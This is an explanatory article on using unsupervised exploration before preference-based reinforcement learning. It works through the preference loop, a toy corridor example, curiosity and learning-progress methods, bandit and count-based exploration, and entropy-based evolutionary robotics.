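# Unsupervised exploration as the first stage of preference-based reinforcement learning

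## Learning from comparisons, and why the first questions are hard

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. Normally the agent receives a number, called the reward, after each action and learns to make the total reward as large as possible. In preference-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a person's choices instead of a ready-made reward. The person repeatedly watches two pieces of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one.

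In some of these systems, the agent first acts in its environment for a while with no task and no feedback, and the person starts answering questions only afterwards. Researchers call this first stage an exploration phase. Its value depends on how hard it is to get answers from a person and how much an agent that has learned nothing yet can learn from them.

People use comparisons because reward functions are hard to write. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera sees no dirt. The robot can earn that reward by covering the dirt instead of removing it. Some goals are hard to specify at all. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, mention scrambling an egg. Most people can recognise the result, but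 it is unclear how to define it in terms of a robot's sensor readings.

### States, policies and trajectories

At each moment the environment is in some state, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. The agent chooses an action, and the environment moves to the next state, often partly by chance. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. A segment is a short piece of a trajectory.

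An agent may also build a transition model (or dynamics model), which estimates the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The agent can use this model to predict where a plan would lead before trying it. Many methods have no such model and adjust the policy directly from experience.

Wirth and colleagues combine these pieces in what they call a Markov decision process with preferences. It has states, actions, a distribution over starting states, transition probabilities and a discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later outcomes count for less. In place of a reward function, it has, for every pair of trajectories, a probability that the person prefers one to the other. The agent never observes these probabilities, only a limited number of the person's choices.

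### The preference loop

Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, built the version of the method that later deep-learning systems took over. It goes round in a loop:

1. The current policy acts and produces trajectories.
2. The program picks two segments, one to two seconds long, and shows them to the person as video clips. The person picks one, calls them equally good, or declines to compare them. Each such request is a query.
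3. The program fits a reward model, a neural network that scores each state and action, so that the clips the person chose get the higher totals.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy against those scores, and the improved policy produces the next trajectories.

The link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write $\hat r(s,a)$ for the reward model's score of action $a$ in state $s$. The probability that the person prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is then

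$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

where each sum runs over the steps of one clip. Only the difference between the two totals matters, as with Elo ratings in chess. Equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. It follows that comparisons of equally long clips cannot settle where zero lies on the reward scale, since adding a constant to every score changes nothing. Christiano and colleagues simply shift the learned rewards so that they average zero.

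To fit the model, the program chooses the $\hat r$ that makes the person's answers most probable. The loss for each answer is the negative logarithm of its probability under the formula. An answer of "equal" counts half for each clip, and the program discards pairs the person could not compare. People make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the choice, so the program assumes that one answer in ten is a coin toss, which changes $P$ to $0.9P + 0.05$.

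Even if unsupervised exploration leads to good first questions, people must keep answering new ones as the policy changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, the reward model captured just part of the task. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never scored, which led to endless rallies.

### Two unknowns at two prices

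The agent starts out knowing neither how the environment works nor what the person wants. An exploration phase is possible because the agent can learn how the environment responds without human input, although it can't learn the person's wishes that way.

How well a program can learn preferences separately from the environment's dynamics depends on what it learns from the answers. Wirth and colleagues point out that a model that scores each action for its immediate merit is independent of the dynamics, and so is often simpler to learn. A model of long-run value depends on what the agent will do next and what will happen as a result. People's judgments can also combine preferences with predictions. *SP3O* (2026) uses a variant of the Bradley-Terry formula that adds to each clip's total an estimate of what the policy would earn after the clip ends. If people judge this way, a clip of a robot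 about to topple loses the comparison even though the robot hasn't fallen yet, and the answer reflects the person's guess about physics as well as their preference.

Wirth and colleagues state the usual view that queries take up costly human time, while an agent can generate trajectories mostly by itself and learn something about the dynamics even from those no person sees. In *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022) still named the number of answers these methods need as their persistent problem.

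Christiano and colleagues reported in 2017 that people gave feedback on about 0.1% of the agents' interactions across their experiments. They used 700 queries for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. Contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query, so a run took between half an hour and five hours of human time. To teach an agent to keep level with the other cars in the driving game Enduro, the researchers used about 1,300 queries and 4 million frames of play, or about 3,000 frames per answer.

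Each step is cheap, but a long exploration phase takes many of them. The same researchers estimated that a day of computing for one Atari game cost about $25, and that 5,000 labels at the US minimum wage cost about $36. At those prices, an exploration phase as long as the training itself would have cost about $25 and saved at most $36. The phases used in practice can be far shorter. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) had their simulated robots explore for 10,000 steps before asking 400 to 1,400 questions.

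Exploration is also riskier outside a simulator, where a robot can damage itself or its surroundings. *UBP2* (2026) notes that collecting experience can be impractical in high-risk environments, and describes a method that starts with no earlier interactions and no pretrained model of any kind, on the grounds that this is a more realistic test.

### An untrained agent has little to show

The first comparisons in the 2017 system came from a policy with random initial settings. A simulated robot under such a policy mostly twitches. Lee and colleagues say this behaviour covers few states and is incoherent, so the queries are limited and a person will probably find them hard to judge. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024), a review of the field, attributes the lack of variety in the first queries to the policy's random initial settings and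 credits PEBBLE with tackling it.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if two clips of twitching differ by 0.1 in true reward, a person will pick the better one 52.5% of the time. Someone would have to answer the same question about 1,500 times to distinguish that preference from chance with 95% confidence. The reward model pools evidence from many different pairs, which helps, but comparing near-identical clips is still a poor use of a person's answers.

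The timing of the questions makes this worse, because they come most often early in training, when the policy is weakest. Christiano and colleagues lowered the rate of questions as training went on, so that it roughly halved each time the number of training steps doubled. In the Atari games, they also fitted the reward model to the first comparisons before training the policy, because a policy trained on the scores of an untrained reward model may learn something bad and never recover.

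Direct evidence on how badly people judge dull pairs is limited. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that people may mislabel a segment in which the robot hardly moves, and that two segments moving in the same direction are hard to tell apart. This is plausible, but the paper's simulated tests used a scripted teacher, a program that answers by looking up a hidden reward function, and it never made mistakes. Other papers program the difficulty into the scripted teacher. The one in *PB²* (2025) answers at random when two trajectories have similar returns, and the one in *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) skips pairs where neither segment is informative and calls close ones a tie. These rules are assumptions about people, so doing well under them does not show that a method works with people who are confused.

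In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), 50 human evaluators scored behaviour in three games as it happened. Stretches of play that looked nearly the same received very different scores at different moments. But Christiano and colleagues found that people are much more consistent when they compare than when they score, so pairwise choices are probably less inconsistent than this result suggests.

Choosing questions carefully helps only to a point, because if all the candidates show only twitching, whichever is chosen will too. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) call the selection of informative queries a central challenge. The 2017 system already drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it showed, keeping those on which several reward models disagreed most.

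The ordinary loop works despite these difficulties. Starting from an untrained policy, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward on their simulated robots, using 700 human answers per task. The reward model learned something even from ties, provided there weren't too many. Exploration reduces the number of answers needed, but that saving has to be weighed against the steps it uses.

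### What exploration can hand over

An exploration phase can leave four things behind for the stage that follows:

- *The first behaviours to show.* Trajectories from the phase can go straight into the opening queries. If they are varied, the person has real differences to judge.
- *A store of transitions*, each a record of a state, an action and the state that came next. Once a reward model exists, the program can score these old records and train the policy on them, if the learning algorithm can use experience from earlier policies.
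- *A transition model.* The agent can use it to plan, and to work out which behaviours are possible before performing them; the same model might even serve a later task. Wirth and colleagues warn that learning one may take a great many samples, and that a planner may exploit small errors in it and produce plans that fail on the real system.
- *A pretrained policy*, which already moves in some orderly way and which the reward can then bend toward the task.

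A method need not deliver all four products. In the pseudocode of *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference learners, the exploration routine returns a store of transitions and a policy, and there is no transition model. An agent could equally keep the model and discard the policy that gathered the data. The choice matters because the products have different benefits. Varied first behaviours reduce the number of answers needed from the person, while a store of old transitions mainly reduces the number of steps the agent needs.

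### A corridor with eleven cells

We can count the saving in a toy example, a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 10. The agent starts in cell 0 and takes ten steps, each to the left or right. If it pushes against a wall, it stays where it is. The person wants it to finish in one particular cell and judges a trajectory only by where it ends.

An agent that picks left or right at random reaches cell 10 only if all ten steps go right, which has probability 1/1024. About two thirds of its trajectories end in cells 0, 1 or 2. If the program shows random pairs, both trajectories end in the same cell in about 18% of them, which gives the person nothing to choose between. Only about 0.2% of pairs contain a trajectory that reaches cell 10, so the person would have to go through 512 pairs on average to see one. That would take 26 to 43 minutes at three to five seconds per pair. A comparison of cell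 9 with cell 10 would come up about once in 524,000 pairs.

Now take an agent that knows the corridor. It can finish in any cell $k$ by pushing against the left wall $10-k$ times and then walking right $k$ times. This lets it ask about neighbouring cells and halve the possibilities each time. Say the person wants cell 7:

| Comparison of end cells | Answer | Cells still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 6 | 6 | 6 to 10 |
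| 8 or 9 | 8 | 6 to 8 |
| 7 or 8 | 7 | 6 and 7 |
| 6 or 7 | 7 | 7 |

Four answers are enough to identify any of the eleven cells. Three are not enough, because three two-way answers distinguish at most eight cases. Budgets this small occur in research. *PB²* allows 4 to 20 queries in its navigation tasks, and Wirth and colleagues found that good methods needed 5 to 40 preferences on the classic small test problems.

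The agent needs some steps to gain this knowledge, but not many, because two actions in each of cells 0 to 9 make only twenty facts to learn. No person has to watch. The agent does have to explore with some purpose, because one that moved at random would need about a thousand runs to reach cell 10 once.

The example assumes that the person always prefers the agent to end nearer the wanted cell. Halving would fail if the person wanted any even-numbered cell or cared about how the agent walked. This graded preference also helps the ordinary loop, which can learn from random pairs that cell 2 beats cell 0, shift the policy to the right and ask again from there. The loop has serious difficulty when the person cares only whether the agent reaches cell 10, because at least 99.8% of the random agent's pairs are then ties.

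The answers must also be correct, and comparing neighbouring cells makes errors likely. If the reward is minus the final distance from the wanted cell, two neighbours always differ by exactly 1, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 73% chance of a correct answer and only a 29% chance of four correct answers in a row. An agent that can reach every cell can partly fix this by comparing cells that are farther apart. Comparing cell 2 with cell 9 splits the corridor at the same point as comparing 5 with 6, and a person who wants cell 7 answers the wider comparison correctly 95% of the time.

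The corridor is also tiny, and the agent has a perfect model of it. The simulated robots of 2017 had dozens of degrees of freedom, so no agent could list every outcome and halve the list, and any transition model it learned would be wrong in places.

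## Curiosity and bandit methods for exploring without a task, 1991 to 2010

An agent with no task still has to choose its next action, and random choices explore slowly, as the corridor showed. Between 1991 and 2010, researchers developed two kinds of rule that explore faster. Roboticists rewarded the agent for getting better at predicting the results of its actions. Researchers studying slot-machine problems had the agent favour options it had rarely tried. Neither group was working on preference learning, but both kinds of rule can run before a person has answered any questions.

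Psychologists say that people are intrinsically motivated when they do something for its own sake. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, describe how to carry this idea over to machines. The agent receives an intrinsic reward, a score it computes for itself, which the program usually adds to the reward for the task:

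$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{int}} + \beta\, r_{\text{ext}}$$

Here $r_{\text{int}}$ is the intrinsic reward, $r_{\text{ext}}$ is the task's reward, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. Before the first question there is no task reward, so $\beta$ is 0. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise the remaining intrinsic term. The hard part is finding an $r_{\text{int}}$ that leads the agent to learn something useful.

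### Rewards for surprise and for improvement

*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes an agent with a controller, which chooses actions, and a world model, a transition model that predicts the next observation. In an earlier version, which Schmidhuber (2010) dated to 1990, the controller's reward was proportional to the model's prediction error. The controller therefore learns to choose actions that lead to observations the model predicts badly. The model trains on those observations and improves, so the reward for them falls and the controller moves on to others. Schmidhuber called this curiosity and boredom.

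The scheme relies on errors going away with practice, but if part of the environment behaves randomly, the model's errors there persist and the controller keeps collecting rewards for them.

Suppose an agent can look at a blank wall, look at a screen that shows a random brightness between 0 and 1, or pull a lever whose effect takes practice to predict. Its prediction error for the wall is 0. Its best guess for the screen is always 0.5, which is wrong by 0.25 on average however long it looks. Its error for the lever starts at 0.5 and shrinks by 1% with each pull. If the agent always chooses the option with the largest expected error, it pulls the lever 69 times, until the error there drops just below 0.25. It then watches the screen forever, although about half of the lever's original error remains.

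Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) point out in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* that a robot that seeks prediction errors might keep running into walls at speed because it can't predict how it will bounce. The bounce obeys the laws of mechanics, but to predict it the robot would need to know every physical detail of its body and the wall. An outcome that is too hard to predict therefore traps the agent in the same way as a random one.

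Schmidhuber's remedy in 1991 was to reward improvement in the predictions. He added a confidence module, a third component that learns how large the world model's error tends to be in each situation. After each action the program trains both the model and the confidence module. The intrinsic reward is the amount by which the expected error has fallen:

$$r_{\text{int}} = C_{\text{before}} - C_{\text{after}}$$

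where $C$ is the confidence module's estimate of the error in that situation. The controller uses Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, to maximise the discounted sum of these rewards. This lets it pass through dull places on the way to instructive ones.

With this reward, the agent in the example keeps pulling the lever, because the 70th pull still reduces error by 0.0025, while another look at the screen doesn't reduce error at all. After 400 pulls, the lever's error is below 0.01.

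Schmidhuber tested the idea in a simulated two-dimensional world of only 100 states, whose reactions were partly random and partly fixed. He measured the model's error on the fixed reactions only. This error fell up to 10 times faster than under random search, because the agent soon concentrated on the states where its predictions could still improve.

The reward also depends on the difference between the error in one situation just before and just after a single experience. Oudeyer and colleagues objected that chance can easily hide such a small difference. They also argued that the comparison fails for a learner that simply memorises what happened, because its error on that exact situation drops to zero after one try whether or not it has understood anything.

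### Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, step by step

Averaging errors over a longer period gives a steadier measurement, but if a robot can do several things, a change of activity may then look like learning. Suppose its predictions are off by 0.4 when it grips objects and by 0.1 when it looks around. If it switches from gripping to looking, its recent average error falls by 0.3 and it receives a reward, although it has learned nothing.

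Oudeyer and colleagues designed Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, or IAC, to compare errors only within the same kind of situation. The robot starts without a list of kinds and has to form one from its own experience:

1. *Store.* The program joins the robot's sensor readings and motor settings into one list of numbers, which is a point in the sensory-motor space. It stores each point together with the sensor readings that followed.
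2. *Split.* At first the whole space is one region. When a region has collected a set number of records, the program cuts it in two along one dimension, such as the speed of a wheel. It places the cut so that outcomes vary as little as possible within each half.
3. *Predict.* Each region has its own predictor, trained only on the records in that region. In the experiments this predictor looked up the nearest stored cases.
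4. *Track the error.* After each action, the program adds the squared prediction error to a list for the region concerned.
5. *Measure the progress.* The program compares the region's recent average error with its average some visits earlier.
6. *Act.* The robot considers a sample of possible actions, finds the region each would fall into, and takes the one whose region shows the most progress. It also takes a fixed share of actions at random, so that it can notice when a neglected region has become learnable.

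For region $n$, the learning progress is

$$L_n(t) = \bar e_n(t-\tau) - \bar e_n(t)$$

where $\bar e_n$ is a running average of the errors in that region, with a smoothing setting of typically 25, and $\tau$ is typically 15. The time $t$ counts visits to the region, so the robot can leave an activity and come back later without spoiling the comparison.

The robot's error stays low in regions it has mastered and high in regions that are random. It makes no progress in either, so it spends most of its time in regions where its error is still falling.

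### A robot dog on a play mat

Oudeyer and colleagues tried IAC on an AIBO, Sony's robot dog. They put it on a baby's play mat with toys it could see, bite or hit, but it couldn't walk. Each action specified up to five numbers: the sideways and vertical angles of the head, the strength and angle of a leg swipe, and the depth of a crouching bite. The robot had three yes-or-no sensors, which detected whether it saw a tagged object, whether it had something in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it.

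The robot had to learn to predict these three readings from its five motor settings. The program did not specify that biting works only when the head points at the right toy, or that the robot must look at a toy to detect that it has made it swing. Most random actions would leave the mouth and movement sensors unchanged. Each action took about a second, and the toys then came to rest, so every action started from the same situation.

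In the run the researchers describe in detail, the robot began with random actions, then for a while only moved its head. Next it bit in all directions, then swiped in all directions. After that it looked back and forth around one of the toys. Finally it repeatedly bit the toy that could be bitten, and later repeatedly swiped at the toy that could swing. This order roughly matches the number of settings each action uses, which is two for looking, three for biting and four for swiping.

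A single run on the robot took hours, so the researchers recorded several thousand of its actions, fitted a model of the play mat to them, and ran IAC 200 times inside the model. The simulated robot reached a period of repeated successful biting in all 200 runs, and one of repeated successful swiping in 78% of them. Only 34% of runs followed the full sequence, from looking around to untargeted and then targeted biting and swiping. The robot therefore only tends to follow these stages, and the stages depend somewhat on how the researchers defined a peak in the activity curves.

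For preference learning, the successful bites and swipes matter more than their order. If a person began comparing the robot's behaviors after such a run, the robot could show them a bitten toy and a swinging toy. Early in the run, it would mostly have shown bites and swipes at the air. The 200 simulated runs also show how a learned model can save time on a real robot, although the researchers used the model only to study the exploration method.

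### What it costs to measure progress

Oudeyer and colleagues used a simpler simulation to measure how much faster IAC learned. A two-wheeled robot had to predict its distance from a toy that responded to sounds the robot made. Sounds in one frequency band made the toy move at random, and sounds in a second made it jump to the robot, which was easy to predict. Only the third band gave the robot something substantial to learn, because those sounds made the toy stand still, so the distance depended on the robot's own wheels.

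The program first split the sounds after 250 actions, at a frequency of 0.35, close to a true boundary at 0.34. The robot then concentrated on the easy sounds and later moved to the ones that made the toy stand still. Across 100 repeats, it learned to predict the effects of these later sounds about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random, and its final predictions were slightly better.

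At first, however, the random robot was ahead. A third of its sounds fell in the useful band from the start, while the IAC robot was exploring the easy band. IAC's error dropped sharply only after about 3,000 actions. If an exploration phase had ended before then, random actions would have produced the better model of the useful band.

Part of the delay comes from estimating progress at all. Baranes and Oudeyer (2009), in *R-IAC*, use a simple formula for it. They take the last $\zeta$ prediction errors in a region, in the order they occurred, and compare the older half with the newer half:

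$$LP = \frac{\sum_{\text{older half}} e_i - \sum_{\text{newer half}} e_i}{\zeta}$$

In their experiments $\zeta$ is 50, which gives the lever a progress of 0.049 over the first 50 pulls. Progress on the random screen should be zero, but with only 25 errors in each half, the estimate is typically about 0.020 too high or too low. The lever's progress is well above this noise at first, but by the 138th pull it has shrunk to the same 0.020, and the estimate for the screen will exceed it about one time in six. The lever's error at that point is still 0.125, a quarter of its starting value.

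A longer window makes the estimate steadier, but halving the noise takes four times as many errors. With a window of 200, the noise falls to 0.010, but the agent needs 200 tries of an activity to fill the window. During those tries, the agent may keep treating the activity as promising after it has stopped learning from it. Learning progress avoids the noise trap in principle because its average on pure noise is zero, but in practice the agent must try an activity many times to estimate that average well.

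R-IAC, the "robust" version of IAC, changes four things to cope with poor estimates and badly placed cuts:

- It chooses regions by lottery, where IAC always takes the leader. A region's chance is proportional to its progress minus the lowest progress of any available region. With progress of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 in three regions, the chances are two thirds, one third and zero.
- It keeps the large regions after splitting them and goes on measuring progress in both large and small ones. IAC watched only the newest and smallest, so its attention narrowed over time.
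- It places each cut where the two halves differ most in learning progress.
- In 10% of its actions, it picks a region by progress and then, within that region, the action with the largest expected error. Another 60% follow progress alone, and 30% are random.

Baranes and Oudeyer tested IAC and R-IAC on a simulated robot with two arms. A camera on one arm could see the tip of the other arm, a blank wall, or clouds that drifted at random. The robot set four joint angles and predicted the position of whatever the camera saw. Most settings showed only the blank wall. Over 30 simulations of 100,000 actions each, R-IAC had the camera near the tip of the other arm about three times as often as IAC or random choice did, and its predictions were clearly the best of the three. IAC was only slightly better than random choice, so the factor of 2.6 from the simpler test did not hold here.

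Baranes and Oudeyer then chose a position in the camera's view, and the robot had to move its free hand there by running the learned model backwards, from the desired view to the joint angles. The model from R-IAC brought the hand closer than the other two did. In this small example, exploration helped the robot reach goals that were chosen afterwards. The experiment was entirely in simulation, and they left tests of learning speed on complex physical robots for future work.

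They also claim that R-IAC's memory and computing needs grow only logarithmically with experience, but their splitting rule contradicts this. The smallest regions split when they reach 250 records, and together they cover all the robot's experience, so there must be at least 400 of them after 100,000 actions and at least 800 after 200,000. Replacing the 50 most recent errors in each of 400 regions would take 20,000 actions, a fifth of the 100,000-action run.

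Neither version plans ahead. The robot compares only the actions it can take immediately, so it won't cross an area where it has little to learn to reach one where it could learn more. This didn't matter on the play mat, because every action started from the same resting position. It would matter in the corridor, where the agent must take nine steps to the right before it can try anything in cell 9.

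### Slot machines and optimism

The other line of work starts from the multi-armed bandit problem, which has no states. A gambler faces several slot machines, or "arms", with unknown average payoffs, and wants to win as much as possible over many plays. A gambler who plays only the machine that looks best so far may never find a better one, but trying them all equally wastes plays on the bad ones.

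Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proposed a rule called UCB1, for "upper confidence bound". It gives each arm $j$ an index and always plays the arm with the highest one:

$$\text{index}_j = \bar x_j + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{n_j}}$$

Here $\bar x_j$ is the arm's average payoff so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, $n_j$ is the number of times the gambler has played it, and $n$ is the total number of plays. The gambler starts by playing each arm once. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty, which is larger for arms that have been played less.

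Say the gambler has made 100 plays on two arms:

| | Plays | Average payoff | Bonus | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm A | 80 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Arm B | 20 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 1.18 |

UCB1 plays arm B, although A has paid better. If B's average stays at 0.50, the rule plays B 29 times in a row before B's index falls below A's. Researchers call this optimism in the face of uncertainty, because the rule treats each arm as if it were about as good as the evidence still allows. The gambler wins more if the optimism is right, and otherwise gains evidence, which shrinks the bonus.

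Regret, the usual measure of failure, is the difference between what the best arm would have paid on average and what the gambler's choices paid. Lai and Robbins had shown that regret must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of plays. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* proves that simple rules can achieve this rate after any number of plays, not only in the long run. With UCB1, the expected number of plays on a worse arm is at most $8 \ln n / \Delta^2$ plus a small constant, where $\Delta$ is how much less that arm pays on average than the best one. If one of two arms pays 0.1 less on average, UCB1 is expected to play it at most about 11,000 times in the first million plays.

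### From arms to transitions

In an environment with states, an action also determines the agent's next state. An agent may have to take several low-reward steps to reach something it knows little about, so it has to be optimistic about transitions as well as rewards.

*R-MAX* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) did this with a model in which every action in every state initially brings the highest possible reward. The program counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state. Once a count reaches a threshold, the program replaces the optimistic assumption for that action and state with the average reward and transition frequencies it has observed. At every stage, the agent follows the best plan according to its current model.

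The model's optimism about untested actions makes the agent explore without a separate instruction to do so. As long as an untested action seems reachable, the model predicts a very high reward there and the agent plans a route to it. If the prediction is wrong, the agent learns from trying the action. If the agent keeps to actions it has tested enough, its predictions for them are accurate. Its plan must then be close to the best available, because the model is optimistic about everything else. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that the agent attains a near-optimal average reward in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem.

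R-max treats an action as either unknown or known. UCRL2, an algorithm that Thomas Jaksch, Ronald Ortner and Peter Auer published in 2010, makes the change gradual. For each action $a$ in each state $s$, it keeps an estimated distribution $\hat p$ over next states and a confidence set, which contains every distribution $\tilde p$ that still fits the evidence:

$$\sum_{s'} \left| \tilde p(s'|s,a) - \hat p(s'|s,a) \right| \le \sqrt{\frac{14\, S \ln(2At/\delta)}{N(s,a)}}$$

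Here $S$ is the number of states, $A$ is the number of actions, $t$ is the number of steps taken so far, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has tried action $a$ in state $s$, and $\delta$ is a small allowed probability of error. UCRL2 keeps a similar range for each reward. It then finds the model within these ranges that allows the highest average reward, and follows the best plan for that model. If an action led to the right in 8 of its first 10 tries, the permitted models may include one in which it always does, and the agent acts on that model if moving right is useful. The algorithm replans when the number of tries of some action in some state has doubled since the last plan.

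The formula allows for the worst case, so learning is slow. In a version of the corridor where the agent continues without restarting, there are 11 states and 2 actions, or 22 combinations. If the agent spreads 10,000 steps evenly over them, it tries each about 455 times. With $\delta$ set to 0.05, the right-hand side of the formula is still above 2. Two probability distributions can't differ by more than 2 on this measure, so the confidence sets exclude nothing. A learner that could assume the corridor was deterministic would know each result after one try.

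### When nothing pays

Before the first preference question, these methods have no payoffs to use, only uncertainty. Without average rewards, UCB1 plays whichever arm has the fewest plays. In R-max, the agent can assign a reward of 1 to actions it hasn't tested enough and 0 to all others, so it always heads for something unknown. A graded version based on UCRL2 would give each action a reward proportional to $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$, roughly the width of its confidence set. All three approaches visit what the model estimates least well and plan the route there.

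In the corridor, where each run has ten steps and nothing happens by chance, the agent needs to try each action only once in each cell. Suppose it goes right whenever it has no reason to prefer either direction. On its first run, it reaches cell 10 and learns what "right" does in cells 0 to 9. It can then plan a route to any cell to learn what "left" does there. This takes one run for cell 9, one for cells 8 and 7, one for cells 6 to 3, and half a run for cells 2 to 0. The agent learns all twenty facts in 45 steps, whereas an agent acting at random needs about a thousand runs to reach cell 10 once.

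Removing the reward also increases how much the agent has to explore. Much of the efficiency of UCB1 and UCRL2 comes from spending few steps on options that yield little reward. Without a reward, the agent can't safely neglect any option, because a person might later want it. If it spends 99% of its plays on one of two arms, only 1% of its data covers the other, which the next task might make valuable. So the agent has to cover everything it can reach before it asks any questions, and proofs from 2020 onwards give bounds on how many steps this takes.

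Counts also deal with noise, but in a different way from learning progress. Suppose the agent has tried each activity in the earlier example 100 times:

| Intrinsic reward | Wall | Screen | Lever | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0 | 0.25 | 0.18 | Screen, for good |
| Expected drop in error from one more try | 0 | 0 | 0.0018 | Lever |
| $1/\sqrt{N}$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | All three equally |

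A count-based rule doesn't stay at the screen, because the bonus falls each time the agent looks, whether or not its predictions improve. But it spends a third of its time on the wall, where there is nothing left to learn.

Some of the time spent at the screen is useful. The prediction-based agent tries to guess the next brightness and can't, but R-max and UCRL2 estimate how likely each outcome is, and those estimates improve. After 100 flips of a fair coin, for example, the next flip is as uncertain as ever, but the estimated chance of heads has a standard error of only 0.05. A planner will need that estimate if a person later asks for something that depends on the coin.

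The noise trap returns if the noise is part of the state. Suppose the screen shows 20 pixels that are each randomly black or white, and the program treats every picture as a separate state. There are 1,048,576 possible pictures, so nearly every one is new, and the agent can collect the first-visit bonus almost without end. Counting visits works only when the program can tell which differences between states matter. Large spaces are a problem even without noise, because an arm with six joints and ten positions per joint has a million states. IAC was built for such spaces. It groups similar points into regions and needs no list of states, but it lacks the proofs.

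Researchers have since combined the two approaches. *Active learning and artificial curiosity*, an overview on Oudeyer's website, describes work from 2012 that compared learning progress with R-max and with exploration bonuses. This work led to zeta-R-max, a variant designed to be more robust than R-max in complex environments that change over time. Visit counts are a poor guide in such environments because visits made before a door was locked reveal little about the door now. Instead of using prediction, other roboticists rewarded a robot for the entropy of its sensory-motor states, which measures how evenly it spreads its time over them.

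### Duelling bandits explore the person's wishes

The duelling bandit problem, which Yisong Yue and colleagues introduced in 2009, is easy to confuse with this sort of exploration because it also uses comparisons. The learner picks two arms at a time and observes only which one wins, never a payoff. It estimates from these results how often each arm beats the others, and uses counts and confidence bounds to choose the next pair.

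If the arms are pieces of behaviour and a person decides each duel, the bandit method chooses queries to reduce uncertainty about what the person likes. In the corridor, the arms could be the eleven end cells, which make 55 possible pairs. The learner can only compare cells the agent can reach, so the agent has to find them first.

The two kinds of exploration can overlap. If the agent has to perform both behaviours to show them to the person, the program can store the resulting transitions and use them to improve its model. But the agent can't learn which cell the person prefers just by walking up and down the corridor.

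## Maximising the entropy of a robot's sensors and motors, 2010 to 2014

*Open-Ended Evolutionary Robotics* (Delarboulas, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2010) proposed scoring a robot's controllers by how varied its sensor readings and motor commands are. The program measures this variety after each run and keeps the controllers that produce more of it. Unlike measuring learning progress, this doesn't require the robot to train predictors and record their errors.

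The team had in mind swarms of small robots with little memory and computing power. They worked in evolutionary robotics, which improves a robot's controller, the policy that turns sensor readings into motor commands, by making random changes to it and keeping those that raise a score called the fitness. Researchers usually ran this process in a simulator, but a controller that works there can fail on the real robot. Evolving the controller on the robot itself avoids this problem, but the robot must then be able to compute the fitness from its own data, without a map or a human judge.

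### From readings to a score

The method has five steps:

1. *Record.* At each time step, the program stores the sensor and motor values as one list, as IAC does. The robot in the experiments had eight infra-red sensors and two motors, which makes ten numbers per step, and a run lasted 2,000 steps.
2. *Group.* The program compares each new list with the centres of the groups it has formed so far. If even the nearest centre is farther away than a threshold $\varepsilon$, the new list becomes the centre of a new group. Otherwise it joins the nearest group. Each group is a sensory-motor state.
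3. *Count.* For each state, the program works out the share of the run that the robot spent there.
4. *Score.* It computes the entropy of these shares.
5. *Evolve.* It adds random noise to the controller's settings, runs the changed controller for 2,000 steps, and keeps whichever of the two has the higher entropy.

If the robot visited $p$ states and spent $n_i$ of its $T$ steps in state $i$, the entropy is

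$$F = -\sum_{i=1}^{p} \frac{n_i}{T} \ln \frac{n_i}{T}$$

Entropy measures how hard it would be to guess the robot's state at a randomly chosen moment. A robot that divides its time equally among four states scores $\ln 4 = 1.386$. If the shares of its time are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, it scores about 0.168, and a robot that never moves scores 0. With $p$ states the score can't exceed $\ln p$, so a controller can raise its score either by spreading its time more evenly or by finding new states. A fifth state would raise the maximum to $\ln 5 = 1.609$.

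Sensor values are continuous and almost never repeat exactly, so without grouping, nearly every step would count as a separate state. The score would then be useless, because it would be $\ln 2000 = 7.60$ for nearly every run.

The grouping takes little computation because it handles each reading once, as it arrives, but this also makes the result depend on the order of the readings. With a single sensor and a threshold of 0.2, the readings 0.10, 0.25, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.12, in that order, form two states with three and two visits, and the entropy is 0.67. If 0.25 comes first, all the other readings except 0.50 join its state. The visits then divide four to one and the entropy falls to 0.50, although the readings are the same.

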